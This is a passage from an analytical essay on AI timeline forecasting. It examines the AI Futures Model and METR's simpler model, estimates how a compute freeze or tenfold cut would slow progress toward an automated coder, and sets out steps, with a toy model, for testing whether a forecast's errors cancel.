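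Kokotajlo's final median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They reached these earlier dates even though the AI Futures Project had just corrected an error that made its forecasts too early. The model was built as if humans alone produced the current pace of progress, so it underestimated the effective compute behind recent gains in time horizon. It then applied that low figure to a future in which AI helps, and so predicted the automated coder too soon. The error was harmless while AI contributed almost nothing, but it grew as AI contributed more.

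In early November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Cotra (2026) read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

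In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that below 4 percent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

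Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI's speedup reached 1.7 in November, and the median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

Selecting simulations this way is a form of tuning. If the model has a structural error that makes a 1.7-fold speedup too rare, the selected simulations are those whose parameters happen to compensate for it, as a low efficiency compensated for friction in O'Hagan's simple machine. Their match with November is therefore little reason to trust their results for 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but could not reach strong conclusions, so nobody yet knows which parameters or equations should change.

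Others dispute what caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers a rise in experiment compute a likely driver. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running when the METR report came out, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speedup in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. That speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length. Anthropic's speedup may be the same jump a year later. If either is right, the 1.7 figure is too high and the forecasts based on it are too early.

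### If the original date turns out to be right

Suppose a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 after all. Would that show that the original model was sound?

There is a case that the old model was more accurate than its replacement on the point that matters most. The largest item in the December list was the two years for early help from AI, and the November evidence suggests that this help was stronger than the revised model allowed. Simple scoring would also favor the old model, by more than five to one, if the superhuman coder arrived before that model's median date. The old model by definition gave this a 50 percent chance, while the December model gave it 9 percent.

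The argument against crediting the old model if its date proves right is that its errors remain errors whatever happens in 2027. Research has diminishing returns and experiments use computing power, and the model ignored both. If those omissions made its date years too early and the date still proves right, other errors must have made it too late by about as much. Nobody has identified those other errors or explained why they should be the same size. Berkeley made a similar complaint about calculus, but he could show why its two errors cancelled.

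The scoring argument would also justify restoring known bugs, which no one would do. The old model gave about a 55 percent chance of an arrival by the end of 2027 before the critics' corrections and about 30 percent after them, so an arrival by then would favor the version with the bugs by nearly two to one.

The second answer is the better one for the model's equations, though the forecasters would deserve credit for insisting that 2027 was plausible when most people did not. A fairer test of the equations is whether the intermediate steps were right, and so far the results look mixed. AI's speedup of research was well behind the scenario in August and, on METR's estimate, ahead of it in November, which is not the path the scenario described. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario's time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their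 own internal work. At 80 percent success, the scenario's were more than 100 times as long. Some gap was to be expected because real work is messier than METR's test tasks, but when a model's horizons are that far from practice, forecasters cannot claim that its date followed from them.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a version with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It is a good example of how to present a simplified model because Kwa says whether the simplifications make the predicted date earlier or later.

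The model has two equations. The first gives the speed at which software efficiency, S, improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β).

L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so they can put twice as much labor into each one if AI does half of all tasks, and 100 times as much if it does 99 percent. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. In the second equation, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows, approaching 1 without reaching it.

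With Kwa's estimates of the parameters, the median date for AI to do 99 percent of AI research and development is in 2032. Kwa calls three of the assumptions deliberately conservative:

- AI never does all of the work.
- It cannot make up for a slow task by doing more of another.
- Time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially.

Leaving out any separate improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, also makes the date later. Kwa names one simplification that makes the date earlier, the formula for combining labor and computing power. A second simplification seems to have the same effect. In Kwa's model, a task that AI can do never holds up the research, whereas in the AI Futures Model, AI at first does such tasks only somewhat faster than people, which should slow the research.

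The formula that Kwa names is the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists use for combining inputs. If research effort is R and labor's share is a,

R = L^a · C^(1−a).

The AI Futures Model uses a more general one, called CES (constant elasticity of substitution):

R = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, CES turns into Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. The AI Futures Model's median value for ρ is −0.15. Its developers avoided Cobb–Douglas because it implies that unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, though Kwa doesn't find that implication so implausible.

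The difference is minor as long as the changes are moderate. The table shows how research effort changes when labor grows and computing power stays fixed, with labor's share set at 0.25, which is within Kwa's range.

| Labor multiplied by | Research effort, Cobb–Douglas | Research effort, CES with ρ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 10,000 | 10 times | 4.0 times |
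| 1,000,000 | 32 times | 5.2 times |
| no limit | no limit | 6.8 times |

Kwa argues that the choice of formula has little effect because the ratio of labor to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period. The table supports this argument, since Cobb–Douglas overstates research effort by 7 to 30 percent for changes of that size.

A developer of the AI Futures Model replied that the ratio does not stay within that range in their model, because AI can eventually do all of the coding. Human programmers are then no longer a bottleneck, and effective labor can grow far more than 100-fold. The developer accepted that Cobb–Douglas is a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, where AI never does everything.

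Both are right about their own models, and the exchange shows why listing the direction of each error is not enough. The Cobb–Douglas error is small only because the model also rules out full automation, which keeps the ratio down. Allowing full automation would make the model more realistic and remove an error that makes the date too late, but it would also enlarge the Cobb–Douglas error, which makes the date too early.

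Kwa would have liked to check the model against data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible. The model mainly describes the effect of AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. The calibrated regime therefore contains almost none of the influence that dominates the forecast, so a model that treated AI's help quite wrongly could still match the data up to 2024.

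In a later discussion, Kwa suggested a partial check based on how much AI's help changed over one year. Suppose AI could do at most 20 percent of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.6. If the log-odds of that share keep rising at the same rate, AI will do 95 percent of the work about four years after the start of 2026. Kwa took the 1.6 from the AI Futures Model's website, but one of the model's developers replied that the figure should have been 1.8. Using 1.8 shortens the wait to less than three years.

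## AI forecasts when computing power stops growing or is cut

METR's model and the AI Futures Model are both calibrated on data from years when AI companies kept adding computing power. That growth could end because money runs out, chipmakers can't keep up, or governments agree to stop it. People who want to slow AI down would like to know how long a limit on computing power would delay it, but a forecaster can answer only by applying a model to conditions unlike those it was calibrated on.

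### A shortcut for a compute freeze

One of the AI Futures Model's developers answered this question in an online discussion and explicitly used offsetting errors as a defence. Another participant had guessed that if compute stopped growing, AI would progress at about a quarter of its usual speed. The developer checked this guess with a simplified calculation.

The calculation starts with research effort. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and human labor about twofold, and the developer expected both to slow by 2030, to about twofold and 1.5-fold. Surveys and interviews suggested that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. The developer assumed that 100 times as much labor raises it threefold. At those rates, compute adds roughly 40 percent a year to research effort and labor roughly 15 percent, so compute's share of the growth is

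ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7.

A freeze on compute would therefore leave research effort growing at 30 percent of its former rate. Software progress would slow gradually, because the company would still have its existing compute. As further improvements got harder, research effort would no longer grow fast enough to make up for it. The developer estimated that software progress would average about half its former speed over the first 12 years.

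If training compute and software efficiency each provide half of the growth in effective compute, a compute freeze removes the first contribution and halves the second. That leaves a quarter of the original growth, so the shortcut gives a fourfold slowdown.

The full model's results agreed with the simplified calculation. With Kokotajlo's parameters at the time, the model put the automated coder in 2030 if compute kept growing and in 2039 if compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, a wait of about 12 years from that date instead of three. The developer had done the simplified calculation before running the model, so it was a prediction of the model's results rather than a fit to them.

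But the shortcut omits two things that matter a lot in the full model. One is AI labor, which would keep research effort growing even with compute frozen, so omitting it makes the predicted slowdown too large. The other is a limit on extra coding labor, which can never raise research effort more than 15-fold without more compute. The shortcut instead uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which more labor always brings more progress, and this makes the predicted slowdown too small. The developer suggested that these two omissions and some smaller ones might roughly cancel in this case.

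The developer seems to have inferred from the matching answers that the errors cancel, without measuring either one. The errors are linked, because the bottleneck mainly limits what AI labor can add and so depends on how much AI labor there is, but this doesn't make them equal. The bottleneck grows from almost nothing to severe as AI labor increases, so the balance between the errors should shift as AI improves.

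### The same shortcut two years later

The developer also ran the full model with a freeze at the start of 2029. The automated coder then arrived in March 2031, 2.2 years after the freeze instead of 1.2, a slowdown of less than twofold.

The developer did not work out the shortcut for this case, but its own assumptions are enough to do so. Let u be the speed of software progress as a fraction of its speed before the freeze. If software had been improving steadily and the growth rate of research effort drops from r to 0.3r, the model's rule for software progress gives

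u = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7·e^(−0.3rt)),

where t is the number of years since the freeze and r is ln(1.4 × 1.15), or about 0.48. Software progress falls to 76 percent of its former speed after one year, 55 percent after three and 34 percent after 12. The average over the 12 years is 49 percent, which supports the developer's estimate of half.

The table compares the waits for the automated coder, in years from the freeze.

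| Freeze at the start of | No freeze | Fourfold rule | Shortcut with gradual slowing | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.2 | 13 | 14 | 12 to 13 |
| 2029 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Both versions of the shortcut work well for a freeze in 2027 but badly for one in 2029. For the 2029 freeze, the fourfold rule predicts the automated coder in late 2033, and the gradual version predicts it in mid-2032, more than a year after the full model's date.

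Part of the fourfold rule's error comes from using an average over 12 years, when the wait after a 2029 freeze is much too short for software progress to slow that far. The gradual version corrects this but still predicts too long a wait. Even if software progress didn't slow at all, losing the half of progress that comes from training compute would stretch 1.2 years to 2.4, which is already longer than the full model's wait. The shortcut must also omit something that speeds progress up.

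AI labor is the obvious candidate to explain the gap, since in this run AI is about a year away from doing all the coding when the freeze begins. If so, the two omissions no longer cancel, and leaving out AI labor causes the larger error. A software share above half of progress could explain only part of the gap. Estimates of that share collected in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* run from 35 to 55 percent, and at 55 percent the gradual version still gives a wait of about three years. The developer did not report a run with AI labor switched off, so the size of each error in 2029 is unknown. The claim that the errors cancel covered only the 2027 freeze, and the figures don't support extending it.

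The effect of a freeze probably depends on how close the automated coder is when the freeze begins, not on the calendar year. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder has since moved to November 2027. If that is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come less than a year before the automated coder, so the developer's 2029 case is now the better guide to such a freeze. The earlier estimate of a fourfold slowdown is probably now too high.

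A late freeze has a larger effect after the automated coder arrives. In the full model, the 2029 freeze triples the time from automated coder to superintelligence, from 1.33 years to four. The developer thought this slightly underestimated the slowdown, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware.

### Two wrong ways to model a tenfold cut

Cutting a company's compute, unlike freezing it at its current level, exposes a fault in how these models define effective compute.

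Another analysis built on the AI Futures Model asked what would happen if a company lost nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. The usual definition is

E = C × S,

where C is all the training compute the company has ever used and S is its current software efficiency. Two earlier models of AI takeoff, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's, also multiply training compute by software efficiency, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes.

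Taken literally, the formula implies that a better algorithm found today improves a training run that finished last year. This is false, but it hardly matters while training compute and software efficiency grow steadily. If both double every year, the formula always overstates effective compute by a factor of exactly two. Forecasters compare effective compute with that of existing models, so this constant factor cancels, and data from before the cut can't reveal the structural error.

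After a sudden cut, both obvious ways to set C misestimate the slowdown. Dividing C by ten overestimates it, because this makes the company's AI much less capable overnight, although the company still has the models it trained. Leaving C alone underestimates the slowdown, because every software improvement then upgrades all past training, and effective compute keeps growing almost as fast as software even though the company is doing very little training.

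Suppose training compute and software efficiency each doubled every year until compute was cut. After the cut, annual training compute stays at a tenth of its old level and software efficiency grows by 50 percent a year. The last column weights each year's training compute by that year's software efficiency, and the other columns are scaled to match it before the cut.

| Years after the cut | Past total divided by ten | Past total kept | Average of the two | Correct effective compute |
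|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 160 | 93 | 117 |
| 2 | 54 | 256 | 155 | 143 |
| 3 | 104 | 408 | 256 | 181 |

At the moment of the cut, one method is exactly right and the other is ten times too low, so their average is less accurate than the first method alone. The average passes the correct value during the second year and keeps rising, and by the third year it is 41 percent too high. By the fifth year both methods are too high, so no average of them can be right.

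### Deriving the slowdown from the flow of training

The analysis fixes the definition instead. If T is the training compute that the company uses per year, effective compute grows by

E′ = S × T,

so new software improves only new training. The growth rate of effective compute is then S × T / E. A tenfold cut in T lowers this rate tenfold at once. The rate then recovers, because software keeps improving while effective compute is growing slowly, and it settles when both grow at the same rate.

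To measure the lasting slowdown, the analysis compares two companies with the same effective compute. One has frozen its compute, and the other has cut its compute to a tenth and then frozen it. Let N be how many times slower the second company progresses. Once both have settled, each company's software grows at the rate S × T / E. The second company has a tenth of the first's T and grows N times slower, so it must have 10/N times the software efficiency to have reached the same E.

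As in Kwa's model, software's growth rate is research effort divided by S^β, so a higher β makes good software harder to improve. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of k, the second company is slower by k for its lost effort and by (10/N)^β for working on software that is already better:

N = k × (10/N)^β.

Solving for N gives

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

With β = 1 and k = 2.5, the figure from the freeze calculation, N is the square root of 25, which is 5. As a check, the second company has twice as much software efficiency (10/5), so improvements are twice as hard, and it has 2.5 times less research effort. Multiplying 2 by 2.5 gives 5, which matches N.

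If ideas never get harder to find, β is zero and N is 2.5. A β of 0.5 gives an N of 4.0, and a β of 2 gives 6.3. If ideas get harder to find extremely fast, software can hardly make up for lost compute and N approaches 10.

Simulations over the model's whole range of parameters gave a median slowdown factor of about six, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. At the median parameters, the slowdown varied little with AI's capability at the time of the cut, from 5.2 to about 6. When the cut came two years before the automated coder, the median was about five. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current speed of software progress. The next largest source is how strongly research effort depends on compute, which the model's developers estimated by polling AI researchers.

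The sixfold slowdown is relative to a company whose compute has stopped growing. The slowdown relative to the current trend would be larger, because freezing compute already slows progress.

The method still has a structural error, but its direction is known. It treats all of a company's training as one continuous run, although companies sometimes have to start from scratch to use a new design. Starting from scratch takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. According to the analysis, a real cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than estimated. The analysis includes no search for an opposite error that might offset this one.

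The figure also doesn't cover what happens when a cut ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that moving compute away from AI research leaves an overhang, so progress spikes if companies move the compute back. In the equation above, growth is proportional to T, so restoring the lost compute immediately makes effective compute grow ten times as fast, at a company that has meanwhile built up better software than it could fully use. Multiplying the length of a temporary cut by five-sixths would therefore overestimate the time gained.

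### Why steady growth hides what compute does

All these estimates depend on how much of past progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows why the historical record alone is not enough to separate the two.

Their model has two equations. An AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiment compute, with ideas getting harder to find. When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithms end up growing at a fixed multiple of its rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

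γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiment compute. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at nearly constant rates, so the data determine the overall multiplier but not the separate values of γ and λ/β. A large γ with a small λ/β fits the data as well as a small γ with a large λ/β.

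Within the model this doesn't matter, because halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon whatever the parts are. But a different model fits the same record. Suppose that training compute and algorithms each provided half of the past growth in time horizons. Algorithms could improve only because companies run more experiments, or only because they hire more researchers, with hiring continuing at the same rate. The table gives the growth rate of time horizons in each case, as a share of the past rate.

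| Growth of compute | Algorithms depend on compute | Algorithms depend on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 100% | 100% |
| Halves | 50% | 75% |
| Stops | 0% eventually | 50% |

This is the same ambiguity as the one between Wright's law and Moore's law. The two worlds can't be told apart while compute and staff both grow steadily, and their predictions differ most for a compute freeze.

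Whitfill and colleagues choose the first world and combine it with OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. In their forecast, an AI with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

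The seven years depend on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the time before any such explosion. If AI labor matters more than they assume, their forecast dates are too late.

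Whitfill and colleagues also identify an error in the other direction. In two families of open models, the gain in time horizon from extra training compute seemed to shrink slightly at larger scales. Allowing for this curvature lengthened the delay for a one-week task from two years to seven. They present the adjustment as a robustness check and leave the missing AI labor as a condition, rather than claiming that the two errors roughly cancel. This is more useful because readers can decide separately whether to believe in an intelligence explosion.

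By one calculation, if labor has about two-thirds of the weight in research, as estimated for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute would lower the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The same weight would have a larger effect on the calculation for a freeze in compute. With compute growing threefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, compute would supply a little over half of the growth in research effort rather than 70 percent.

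### Experiments that hold compute fixed

Unlike the trend, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families can be used to isolate the effect of compute. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with essentially the same algorithms, so differences within a family come almost entirely from compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope for both families on every benchmark explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute raised this to 95 percent.

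This gives a γ of about 0.45. Subtracting compute's contribution from past growth then implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95 percent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. The experiment also doesn't show why algorithms improved, so it can't distinguish between the two worlds in the table.

Even a direct measurement of algorithmic progress can include some of the effect of growing compute. Many algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help more in larger training runs. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which introduces work by MIT FutureTech, says such algorithms account for most of the gains in pretraining efficiency over the past decade. A company that found one and then trained a much larger model would credit the algorithm with a gain that partly came from the extra compute.

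Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the size of this error with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so its algorithms seem to have improved 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new algorithms with 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks companies compare models often enough to keep the difference small, and so doubts that it greatly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion.

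That reassurance applies to compute that stays constant. A tenfold cut is harsher, because the company's existing algorithms would also help less in its smaller training runs. The slowdown formula misses this loss because it treats software efficiency as independent of the amount of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on less powerful chips. Better algorithms made up for a lot of missing compute. But the most effective of them work best at large scale, so a company forced to train at a much smaller scale could not count on the same gains.

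Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public model designs with each year's public data sets from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with the same compute. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This is the right kind of experiment because it varies one factor at a time, whereas historically they all changed together. But the training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and designs whose benefits grow with scale would show little of their value in runs that small.

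### Signs that the steady trend has ended

The freeze and cut estimates all start from rates of progress measured while growth was fairly steady, and that period may be over. *METR Time Horizons* notes that in METR's newer estimates, time horizons double about every 3.5 months instead of every seven. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would require the growth rate of compute to have doubled too. If it didn't, their proportional rule was already failing.

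Stronger evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training on particular skills. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to those figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

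A sevenfold change in loss isn't a sevenfold change in AI progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz also relays a worry that the way loss was measured partly explains the shape of the curve, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that two indexes of AI capability show no matching break. METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models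 differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

Still, a break this sharp makes it risky to use pre-2026 rates to forecast AI progress under a compute freeze in 2027. If anyone knew what had changed, the break might also help separate the effects of compute and algorithms, which could not be separated during steady growth.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used compute that had been waiting for it. This fits the flat stretch before the break, and gw argues that METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. The alternative is that AI has begun to do enough of the research to speed it up.

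These explanations predict different delays from a compute freeze. If OpenAI was catching up, progress will slow as the backlog runs out and will again depend on more compute, so a freeze would cause a long delay. If AI labor caused the break, software would keep improving quickly on frozen compute, and the delay would be shorter. OpenAI could help distinguish the two by publishing the training compute behind each point on the curve and retraining some of its older designs at the new scale.

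## How a reviewer can test whether the errors in an AI forecast cancel

Reviewers of AI forecasts usually can't make a company publish its compute figures or retrain its old models. They have the forecast, the model behind it and whatever the authors admit about its faults. With those they can still learn a lot about whether the errors cancel, in seven steps:

1. Write the signed error list, a table giving the direction, size and source of each known error.
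2. Correct each error alone, then all of them together.
3. Vary the parameters that drive each error, and map where the net error stays small.
4. Check outputs on which the errors should not cancel.
5. Test parts of the model against separate data.
6. Compare the model with one that has different equations.
7. State in advance what would show that the cancellation has failed.

A reviewer can do the first three steps with only the model and some estimates. The seventh step comes last because the others show which results to watch for, but the reviewer should write it down before new data arrive.

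### A toy forecast

Suppose a forecaster measures AI progress with a score, x, that starts at 0. AI will be able to do some job when x reaches 10. The forecaster's model assumes that x rises by 2 a year, so the forecast is 5 years.

The model leaves out two things. Compute is growing more slowly, which lowers the rate of progress by s each year. AI is also automating some of the research, which raises the rate by a for every point of x. The true rate is

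dx/dt = 2 − s·t + a·x,

and starting from x = 0 the solution is

x(t) = (s/a)·t + ((2a − s)/a²)·(e^(at) − 1).

If s = 2a, the second term is zero and x = 2t, which is the forecaster's straight line. The boost from automation, a·x, then equals the slowdown, since both are 2a·t. With s = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the true wait is 5 years, as forecast, even though by the fifth year each missing influence changes the rate by 1 unit a year, half the total rate.

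These errors cancel at every moment if, and only if, s stays exactly twice a, and nothing in the toy world keeps that ratio fixed.

### Listing the errors and correcting them

The reviewer can easily fill in the direction of each error on the signed error list, because leaving out the slowdown makes the forecast date too early and leaving out automation makes it too late. To find the size of each error, the reviewer runs the model four times.

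| Errors corrected | Years to reach 10 | Progress after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Slowdown only | 10 | 7.5 |
| Automation only | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| Both | 5 | 10 |

The forecast is exactly right, even though its errors, measured in years, are −5 and +0.9, which add up to about four years too early. The sum is misleading because the errors interact. With the slowdown alone, progress is very slow by the time x gets near 10, so a small speedup from automation saves five years, compared with less than one year without the slowdown.

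Progress after 5 years is a better output for this comparison. Leaving out the slowdown makes it 2.5 too high, and leaving out automation makes it 3.0 too low. These errors sum to -0.5, which is close to the true net error of zero. Reviewers should ask for the size of each error measured both in years and as a difference in progress at a fixed date.

Parameters in larger models also interact. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* discusses the parameter in Tom Davidson's takeoff model that sets how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. Changing it from 0.7 to 0.1 mattered most when the other parameters had conservative values, less when they had Davidson's best guesses, and least when they had aggressive values.

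The four runs show the net effect of the known errors for one pair of values. They can't reveal unlisted errors, and they are only as accurate as the estimates of s and a. The list therefore needs a column for sources, so that a reviewer can check whether both estimates came from the same survey.

### Varying both errors at once

The next table gives the true wait, in years, when each parameter has half its central value, its central value or twice that.

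| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| s = 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| s = 0.4 | never | never | 5.0 |

Doubling both parameters leaves the answer at 5 years. Doubling only a gives

x = t + 5·(e^(0.2t) − 1),

which reaches 10 after about 4.0 years. Doubling only s gives

x = 4t − 20·(e^(0.1t) − 1),

which stops rising when e^(0.1t) = 2. That happens after 6.9 years, with x at about 7.7, so it never reaches 10. (In the equation x then falls, which is unrealistic for a technology, but a score stuck at 7.7 would never reach 10 either.)

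The net error is zero along the diagonal and grows quickly with distance from it. When s is 0.2, the true wait stays within six months of 5 years only if a is between about 0.07 and 0.14. The reviewer can ask whether anyone knows the value of a that precisely.

If the forecaster runs the corrected model once, with both parameters at their medians, the result is 5 years, which matches the original forecast and appears to confirm it. The median wait across all nine combinations of s and a is also 5 years, if the two vary independently and the combinations are equally likely. But in two of the nine combinations x never reaches 10, and in three others it does so at least half a year earlier than forecast.

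In a median run, the two errors are similar in size and cancel. Sampling the errors independently also produces runs where one is large and the other small, so they don't fully cancel.

Treating s and a as independent is also an assumption. If they always rose together, the wait would be 5 years every time. If they moved in opposite directions, the wait would be 3.7 years, 5 years or endless, and the chance of an endless wait would rise from two in nine to one in three. The median would be 5 years in all these cases. The possibility that they move in opposite directions deserves attention for AI, because a lab that is short of compute has less of it for both AI workers and experiments. Authors should therefore report the whole spread of results, not just the median, and explain how they linked the parameters.

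Mapping the net error shows how precisely someone would need to know the parameters. It can't show which cell the real world is in.

### Looking where the errors should not cancel

Climate scientists exposed offsetting errors by comparing the warming of the two hemispheres. An AI forecaster could compare two labs.

In the toy world, suppose one lab faces the compute slowdown but can't use AI in its research, perhaps for security reasons. Another uses AI and has all the compute it wants. After 3 years the first reaches 5.1 and the second 7.0. The forecaster's model predicts 6 for both. The average of the two labs is 6.05, so anyone who checked only the industry average would think the model was excellent.

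A gap between the labs would show that the model is missing something that differs between them, but not what it is, since real labs also differ in talent and strategy. If there were no gap, the reviewer would have some evidence that both missing influences are small, though a third influence could be hiding them.

Testing the parts separately gives an earlier warning. Suppose s has doubled to 0.4 and nobody knows. After one year, the rate of progress is 10 percent below the forecast, but progress itself is only 5 percent below, which is easy to blame on noise. The slowdown, however, is twice what the forecaster allowed for, and someone with figures on compute spending could see that without measuring x. The equivalent check on automation is a trial that measures how much faster researchers work with AI than without it. Even if every part is accurate, the forecast may still be wrong because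 the model combines them incorrectly.

A reviewer can also fit the model separately to different periods. With s doubled, x rises by 1.90 in the first year and 1.68 in the second, so the supposedly constant rate drifts. The same thing happens in O'Hagan's *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), in an example about an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools with it. The simulator has a slightly wrong formula for the cooling. The true temperature peaks at time 2.24. O'Hagan fitted the simulator to 91 observations from each of three periods:

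| Observations between times | Estimated time of peak | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | 5.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 and 2 | 3.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 and 4 | 2.52 | 0.04 |

Each estimate is wrong by several times its stated uncertainty, but the way the estimates shift reveals the fault. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons has also shifted. But this test can miss errors that cancel. While s = 2a, x rises by 2 every year, so the forecaster's constant rate fits every period perfectly.

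### Changing the equations and committing to a result

The steps so far assume that the form of the corrections is right. Suppose instead that AI's help can add at most 0.5 a year to the rate of progress, because people still have to run the experiments. With s = 0.2 and a = 0.1, this version matches the original for two and a half years, until x reaches 5. It then falls behind and reaches 10 after 5.4 years instead of 5.

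The difference is minor for this forecast. If the job had required a score of 20, the original equation would give 10 years, but the version with the limit would peak at 15 and never reach 20. Comparing different equations shows how far ahead a forecast can extend before the choice between them matters. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, since both could share a mistake, as the AI Futures Project's three methods may.

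Finally, the authors should state in advance what results would make them withdraw the forecast. For the toy forecast, they might agree to withdraw the 5-year figure if x is below 3.8 or above 4.2 after two years. By then x would be 3.6 if s alone had doubled and 4.5 if a alone had doubled, so either change would put x outside that range. They could also set limits on the ratio of s to a. With s near 0.2, the date is off by more than six months if s is less than about 1.4 or more than about 2.8 times a.

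Writing the condition down before checking the forecast matters because modelers tend to adjust a model that fails a check until it passes. If the forecast meets the condition, its errors have cancelled well enough so far, but they could stop cancelling the next year.

### Correction terms and sensitivity analysis

Statisticians have tools for several of these steps. The best known is the model-discrepancy term, from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form,

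observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement noise.

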